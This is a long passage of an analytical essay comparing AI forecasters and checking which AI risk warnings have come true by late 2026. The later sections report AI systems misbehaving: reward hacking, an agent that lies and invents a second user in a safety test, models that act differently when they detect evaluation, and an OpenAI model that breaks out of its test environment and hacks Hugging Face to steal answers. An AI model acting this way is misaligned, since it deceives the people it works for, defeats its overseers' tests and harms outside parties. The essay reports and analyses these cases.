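Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the sceptics' rough figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They thought METR had about a 1% chance of finding such abilities by 2030. If it did, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The equation then implies that their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if METR found nothing, so the sceptics would change their estimate a great deal only after a finding they thought very unlikely.

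The institute expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A better question may exist, and the institute invited readers to suggest one. But the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both sides also expected to learn a lot from whether their own colleagues had changed their minds by 2030, which is reasonable only if those colleagues form their views independently of each other.

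The sceptics also thought AI could do great harm, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the worried group did. They put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, while the worried group put it at 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

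Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The 2025 test scores are some evidence against slow change in AI's abilities, but a sceptic can accept them and still think a machine would need a very long time to kill everyone.

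### How both groups have moved since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that a newer panel made in April and May. The panel estimated when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given 2060 and experts 2046 for an "advanced AI" that could pass a hard two-hour Turing test and several other tests.

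The 2022 and 2026 dates aren't comparable, so they don't show that superforecasters have overtaken the experts. The 2026 target is harder, the panel is different, and only nine AI experts answered in 2022. The new dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date is the year when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That year falls between their conditional 50% date of 2050 and 75% date of 2065, so it is probably around 2057.

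The institute's one clean comparison comes from asking the same people twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. This is some evidence that the experts had been nearer the truth if the superforecasters were responding to what AI had done in those months, but not if they were deferring to the experts.

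Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while experts said 2030. Both groups thought the longest task AI could complete that reliably at the end of 2026 would take a person about three and a half hours. METR had already put Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length it can complete 80% of the time has grown as fast, AI passed eight hours around October 2026, and both groups have underestimated its progress again.

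### Did any government choose advisers this way?

Between 2014 and 2024, no government appears to have chosen its AI advisers by their forecasting records. The EU and Britain did not mention such records when they set up their panels.

The US government had less excuse than most because it had paid for the tournament that identified the superforecasters. According to a paper by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, cited by Karger, American intelligence agencies then tried crowd forecasting but did not build the results into their internal reports, although the forecasts were accurate. Analysts had little reason to take part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one. Decision-makers wanted to know the reasons behind a judgement and weren't ready to act on a number alone.

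Karger has some sympathy with them. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he also works, use a forecast of retail sales, but they can see which data and model produced it. The 2022 tournament required participants to write down their reasoning to try to meet the same need. A minister who hired its superforecasters that November would have received careful written explanations, but also a forecast that gave a 2.3% chance to something AI did less than three years later.

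## Did famous voices and company insiders forecast better?

Legislators heard from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies, and seldom from superforecasters. These public figures made their predictions in interviews, podcasts and posts, and rarely attached a probability. Among the political pundits Tetlock studied, the more famous ones tended to forecast worse. Whether the same holds for AI is harder to determine, because anyone who searches ten years of interviews can find examples of famous people being right or wrong.

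The table below includes only predictions made in public from 2015 to 2024, each with a date or a test that anyone could apply. This excludes some of the best-known remarks of the period. Gary Marcus, the emeritus professor who testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Altman wrote in November 2024 that "there is no wall", but neither named anything a reader could measure to test the claim. Altman's suggestion that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away is also excluded, because that could mean eight years or twenty, and he said only that it was possible.

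| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | Computers will have common sense, and people may count them as friends | 2025 | Largely right |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Wrong for 2021, arguable for 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | End of 2027 | Very probably right |
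| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up point before 2032 | End of 2031 | Wrong if Waymo counts |
| Musk, 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in under five years | 2025 | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The largest training run up to 2024 will use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Right |
| LeCun, 2022 | No language model will learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | No date | Wrong on the plain test |
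| Marcus, 2022 | AI will manage no more than two of five set tasks in 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's talk with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | 2025 or 2026 | Roughly right |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | 2027 | Open |

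Eight people and eleven predictions are far too few to rank anybody. They do show what kinds of claim went wrong.

### The famous names

In May 2015 Hinton told *The Guardian* that computers would have common sense within a decade. This seemed far-fetched when chatbots could barely keep to a subject, but by 2025 it was nearly true. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously overtake them within five years, though it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

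He knew more than almost anyone about what neural networks could do with an image. But radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals have to decide whom to trust and whom to hold legally responsible. He made the mistake of turning a claim about what software could do into advice about a profession he didn't work in. A medical school that had followed the advice would have regretted it even if the software had improved as fast as he expected.

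In 2020 Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades named people's forecasts, rates the 2024 claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A model can beat most mathematicians at proofs and still be worse than a child at folding a shirt. On any strict reading of "smarter", though, both of Musk's dates were too early.

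Yann LeCun erred in the opposite direction. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this, because no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun's defenders can say that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, or that the models may have been trained on text about his example. Both are possible, but he had picked the example because it seemed safe.

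Marcus made his position easier to check by offering Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 on what AI would be able to do in 2029. He named five tasks: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed at least three, but he didn't take the bet. It looks closer now than it did in 2022 because AI has advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, though it has been slowest at physical tasks such as cooking. In March 2024 Marcus also correctly predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust way to stop models making things up.

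### A scorecard that rewards caution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most persistent public record of his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and human spaceflight. He has scored them every year since, which few other experts have done.

Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is correct if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it never happens. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* explains why he graded seven of them early, in mid-2026. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He had also predicted that no robot would physically care for old people before 2028, and he has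 yet to see one reliably do even one part of the job, such as helping somebody out of bed.

These were good predictions, and in 2018 many people told Brooks he was too pessimistic about electric cars. But a person who wrote "no earlier than 2040" beside everything would do even better under these rules. The few predictions in which he also said "by" a certain year are a fairer test. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business has since paused its flights for two years, and the other is still building its next vehicle. Brooks introduces this prediction as correct because the flights did not start before 2022, but a few paragraphs later he admits he was too optimistic.

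Brooks's results also depend on how he defines a driverless taxi. For his 50-city prediction, he now counts cars that have a remote human helper, which he didn't allow in 2018. The looser definition makes the prediction more likely to fail, but it still holds easily, since Waymo, the largest American service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. The stricter definition helps another of his predictions, that taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo's customers seem to have that choice already, but Brooks objects that people still advise the cars remotely and gig workers go out to shut their doors. To his credit, he tells readers when he does this sort of marking, which he calls "hemming and hawing".

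His one prediction about chatbots was close. He predicted that no laboratory would build an agent that could hold a long conversation without falling into repeated patterns before 2023. ChatGPT was released a month before 2023 began.

### Two forecasters without a reputation

Daniel Kokotajlo was little known outside AI safety when he published *What 2026 Looks Like* on a web forum in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. The story has a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. Clara Collier, an editor who interviewed him about it in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

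In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum member split the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and marked each one. Adding up the marks for each year gives 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. (The table's bottom row lists 8 and 6 for the last two categories, which doesn't bring the total to 35.) The share that was totally correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The forum member was most impressed by the figure for computing power in the table above, and by the forecasts that models would earn back their training costs within about a year and that 2024's models would not be much bigger than 2023's.

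Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of Kokotajlo's misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is not a neutral judge because he worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, but the dates are matters of fact.

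Nobody knows how many other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that are now forgotten. If there were hundreds, one of them would look prophetic by luck. Luck seems a poor explanation for so many specific correct predictions, though many of them follow from the single guess that companies would keep making language models bigger. A year later, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament still expected spending on training to grow slowly.

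Leopold Aschenbrenner is a less clear case. He was little known to the public when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, but he had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and he soon started an investment fund that would profit if he was right. A two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of his major predictions as on track in mid-2026, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track concern AI's abilities, the pace at which companies scale up training, and their capital spending. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. He also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure that spring was about $60 billion. His central prediction was only that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do a researcher's job by 2027, so it can't be shown wrong even in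 2028.

### Measuring progress in hours

Arguments about whether AI is "smarter than a human" are hard to settle because they have no unit of measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed one in 2025. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself usually does much faster.

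METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the probability of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, which is why a headline about 50% horizons sounds so much better than a boss would think it.

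Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) were among the METR researchers who introduced the measure in March 2025. They put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models instead reached 27 hours and that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that hardly explains a more than fourfold gap.

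This counts against anyone who expected language models to stall after 2022 and in favor of Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, but it is a narrow measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly come from software, machine learning and computer security, have clear instructions and can be marked automatically. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. A horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

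Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the figures for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the newest set of tasks are estimates.

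The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, show how easily these numbers mislead even a specialist. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had been measured at about 12 hours, with error bars from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In November the figure on the new tasks was 27 hours, close to her original forecast.

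The largest dispute is about whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. He found that the models could handle real jobs of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates built on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam is an investor who argues that people expect too much, and he derived the comparison figures from a separate index of test scores, not from METR's own measurements. But other evidence points in the same direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

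### What insiders know, and what they gain

People inside an AI company know things that outsiders have to infer. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power the company has ordered. Since a data centre takes years to build, those orders give them some idea of what AI will be like in two years.

An episode in late 2026 suggests how much inside information can change forecasts. Anthropic let METR look at internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Kokotajlo's group had published forecasts less than three months earlier. Even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's own, the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate implied was less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,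 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027 after reading METR's findings. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put only a 50% chance on it arriving before 2029.

So one look inside an AI company moved the forecasts of some of the best-known AI forecasters by a year or more. Outsiders could not check what METR had seen. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it would help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers, who had more evidence than outsiders, were unsure how to put it together.

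Company insiders also have reasons to exaggerate. A company that promises human-level AI soon will find it easier to raise money and hire people than one that promises it in 2050. Victor Taelin, who runs a small AI firm, said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his firm would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He gave this a clearly testable definition, which was proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction false.

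It is less clear whether OpenAI met its most prominent dated goal. In the autumn of 2025 the company said it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more detail ten weeks later, in November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in one area. Both accounts can be true, since an intern gets help and the November figures are for work done alone. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition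 and judged the result. The November figures deserve more trust than the September announcement because they were less flattering to OpenAI, which released them.

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years somebody might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. He had an interest in saying so, but he was about right. However, his forecast was about conversation, which is what language models are best at, rather than about doing a job.

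### How to make any camp look right

Accurate quotations can support opposing views of the experts' records. A columnist who thinks AI is overhyped can quote Hinton on radiologists, both of Musk's dates and Brooks on taxis. One who thinks the sceptics are in denial can quote LeCun's table and the forecasters who missed the growth in spending. Someone who wants to defend company bosses can quote Amodei. Hinton can look prescient or foolish depending on whether the quotation comes from 2015 or 2016.

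The choice of measure, like the choice of quotation, can change how accurate a forecast looks. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026 his group calculated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario. Eleven days later Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could handle by a factor of more than a hundred. The group looked at the overall pace of progress inside one company, while Naam looked at single tasks inside two others.

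Systematic scoring should help, and people have tried several methods. Brooks scores his own predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* covers many forecasters, with a line or two of judgement on each. The scorecard on Aschenbrenner states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later, though its author used AI to help write the post. The forum member who graded Kokotajlo's predictions by hand then tried to automate the grading with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

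The post *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* proposed using language models to score many more people, modeled on an earlier study of the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. When it asked whom to include, one reader said he could name Gary Marcus, but only because Marcus disagreed with him and he expected Marcus's record to look bad. He suggested choosing at random among people who had made predictions but weren't famous for them.

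That would fix the worst flaw in all these exercises, including the table above, which is that somebody picked the names after the results were in. It wouldn't supply probabilities, which almost none of these forecasts included, so nobody can calculate a Brier score to compare Musk with a superforecaster. The scorecards also don't include how many of the predictions a well-read person would have got right at the time, so there is no way to tell whether 19 out of 35 is brilliant or ordinary.

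### Does the name add anything?

A legislator who saw the table without the names could easily have sorted some of the forecasts by what they claimed. "Smarter than any single human" has no agreed test and requires success at everything. The radiology claim requires hospitals to change as well as software. A figure for computing power extends a trend that anyone can look up. Judging the claims this way would have worked better than relying on fame. Hinton and Musk account for four of the eleven rows, and only one of those four came out well, while the unknown Kokotajlo got his right. The method isn't perfect, since a careful legislator might well have believed LeCun's claim, which was precise, modest and easy to test, but wrong.

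Knowing that a forecaster is famous does not visibly help in judging a specific prediction, although a sample this small could hide a modest effect in either direction. Knowing that the forecaster works for an AI company seems to help when the prediction is about that company's own systems over the next year or two and rests on results that an outside body could inspect. This advantage fades for longer forecasts, because insiders have no unpublished results on systems that far in the future.

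When insiders disagree, the fact that they work at AI companies doesn't show who is right, even about the next year or two. LeCun ran research at Meta and Amodei ran Anthropic, and both could see unreleased models and spending plans. Yet LeCun thought language models would never learn how objects on a table behave, while Amodei thought they would soon talk like an educated adult.

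## Which warnings about AI risk have been borne out?

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told senators that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad mental abilities, a point that had once seemed decades or even centuries away. Hinton and Bengio concluded that humanity might be in danger, but LeCun did not. A good record on capability claims therefore does not prove good judgement about danger, because the danger also depends on who uses AI, how well people defend themselves and whether anyone heeds the warning.

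The table groups some of the best-known warnings that the public or policymakers heard between 2014 and 2024 according to what had happened by late 2026.

| Class | Rule | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm or behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory, and someone has documented it | Biased and mistaken systems; systems that game their objectives; AI-enabled cyberattack |
| Partly borne out | A step towards the harm has occurred, but the full harm or behaviour has not | Systems that behave well only when watched; help with biological weapons |
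| Not borne out so far | The date has passed, and people who looked for the harm found much less than the warning implied | AI deception swaying the elections of 2024 |
| Not yet testable | The date is still to come, and events so far would look much the same whether the warning is right or wrong | Human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 |

The classes do not reflect how hard a warning was to get right. Guessing in 2018 that criminals would use AI took little insight, so a simple count of correct warnings would favour whoever made the safest predictions.

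### Wrongful arrests and missed infections

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, were not yet famous when they gave one of the clearest early warnings about biased systems. In 2018 they tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested Amazon's software the next year, an Amazon executive called the results misleading, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph.

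Amazon's distinction was correct, but face-matching software had similar problems. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST reported that many matching programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. A month later Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, and researchers later cited his case in emails to state legislators. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had found eight Americans wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Police often don't disclose using the software, so the true number is probably higher.

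AI systems also cause harm by making mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was least useful when no doctor had noticed the problem.

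### Systems that game their objectives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak, in order to pass its tests, and shows its real aims only once nobody can stop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper by machine-learning researchers, gave a more practical warning about "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that shuts off its camera so that it sees no mess. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, helped write the paper.

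LeCun was among those who thought such fears were misplaced. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that because machines did not evolve, they would have no drive to survive or dominate unless someone gave them one. In 2023 Andrew Ng tried and failed to get GPT-4 to cause a disaster.

Reward hacking is now well documented. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report, gives Christiano's account of a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, the successor to Ian Hogarth's Taskforce. When a person was blocking the agent's goal, the agent lied to them and invented a second user to support its story. Hinton and Christiano blame the way companies train models, a method Christiano helped to invent, because it rewards a high score rather than real help.

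In July 2026 an AI model hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a test. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safety features switched off. The model got out of its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. This behavior doesn't require an instinct for dominance of the kind LeCun and Zador had in mind. As far as anyone can tell, the model was only trying to score well on the test.

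Bostrom's warning has held up only in part. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano saying that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. But nobody has shown that a system is hiding a long-term plan to take power. A model may behave differently in a test simply because it has learned what evaluators reward.

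Whatever the reason, the change makes tests less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.2. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by less than 1.06, and the examiner learns almost nothing.

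### AI-enabled cyberattack

In February 2018, 26 researchers, many of them at Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale. One of them, Amodei, raised the subject again with the Senate in 2023. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. LeCun still dismissed such alarm, telling a worried senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

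Anthropic has an interest in how people see its technology, but there is now much evidence from other sources that criminals and state-backed groups use general-purpose AI in their operations. It has been less clear how much of an attack AI can carry out alone. TechInformed reports that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covers evidence up to late 2025, found that AI could help at many stages but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. Agents lost track of the task and failed to recover from simple errors.

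Within months the OpenAI agent had broken into a company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling it to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, write that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked companies. Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, organised the 2023 statement on extinction and has reason to publicise such news. But *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which was against its own interest.

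One successful break-in doesn't show that AI can attack reliably. In a benchmark published that May, which Willison describes, agents tried to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120, and most other models with fewer than 15. These results support the 2018 warning that AI would help attackers, but not the stronger claim that attackers will overwhelm defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

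### Help with biological weapons

Amodei's warning about biology was unusually specific. He had a doctorate in biophysics and ran Anthropic, which sold the kind of model he was worried about. Amodei (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that his company had spent six months with biosecurity specialists, studying whether AI could supply knowledge that would-be attackers can't find in textbooks or on Google. He said that current models supplied some of it, incompletely and unreliably. He wrote that there was a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, letting many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

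The warning in the written testimony came with the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The words quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* don't include that condition. Someone who read only that summary would have mistaken a conditional warning for an unconditional forecast.

Amodei based the date on three trends. Each year, companies were using two to five times as many chips to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these trends multiply the effective computing power used in training by roughly 6 to 20 each year. They are a sensible basis for predicting more capable models, but they can't show how much a better model helps an untrained person in a laboratory. Amodei had evidence on that from the biology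 study, but he offered the details only in private briefings, so the public could not check them.

In early 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that existing studies had not shown how much danger open AI models added beyond that from information already online. In a RAND experiment published that January, teams planning a mock attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. The result is more convincing because it went against the position of RAND's head, Jason Matheny, who, by Amodei's account, had raised similar concerns in the Senate the previous March.

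By 2025 the models had improved, and one had outscored most expert virologists on a test. Several companies, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. These precautions show that the companies took the danger seriously, but they fall well short of showing that the models would have given such help. In an independent trial that summer, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks of the sort virologists do. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models have improved since.

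By July 2026, when the two to three years in Amodei's warning ended, nobody had reported a large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help. He had warned about what could happen without safeguards, and companies had added some, so the absence of a reported attack doesn't prove him wrong. Nor does it show that the safeguards worked, since perhaps nobody capable of such an attack was trying. The best-supported part of his warning is that AI would acquire much of the specialist knowledge needed for an attack. Whether that knowledge is enough for a novice is still in doubt, because handling living material takes practical skill that a chatbot's instructions can't supply.

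### The elections of 2024

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that AI's ability to persuade and mislead people was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. He knew the technology but had no special knowledge of voters. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere.

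In October 2023, the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that a larger supply of false stories would change little, because people who want such stories already have plenty to choose from and most others see few of them.

The evidence favours the three researchers. Deception did occur, as in January 2024, when calls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found only 27 AI-generated items that spread widely during the British, French and European elections that summer, and no evidence that AI had measurably changed the American result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive.

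These studies can't rule out small effects, because researchers don't see most private messages and nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. A warning that AI would deceive some voters would count as borne out. But the warnings that drew attention implied a much larger effect, which people looked for in 2024 and didn't find. Later elections could still turn out differently, because the models have improved.

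### From a misbehaving model to a catastrophe

In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to worry about loss of control, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, had been warning of this for three years, so the warning does not come from an entirely new source. The incident supports only part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

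People who make that argument separate its steps themselves. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) treats an AI having the wrong aims and an AI taking over as different problems. In a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith advised his audience to treat whether very powerful AI is coming and whether it would be dangerous as separate questions.

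Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will pursue aims its makers didn't intend, a 20% chance that such an AI would then try to escape human control, and a 10% chance that the attempt would succeed. (These figures are invented.) The chance of a takeover is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%. If tests now convince the listener that AI certainly will pursue unintended aims, the first figure rises to 100% and the total to 2%. However many more models cheat on tests, evidence about that step alone can't raise the total any further.

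The July incident is also slight evidence for the last step, since the agent got past the defences of two companies. But Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI had admitted that the agent was its own. An agent that is caught within days of breaking into one company is far less capable than one that no government can stop.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is equally weak evidence for the other side. Humanity's survival to late 2026 is almost as likely if the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10% as if it is 1%, even if the risk is the same every year. The difference is smaller still if the danger comes only once AI is much more capable than people, as most of those who give the higher figure expect.

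### A coin flip, or a long series of bottlenecks?

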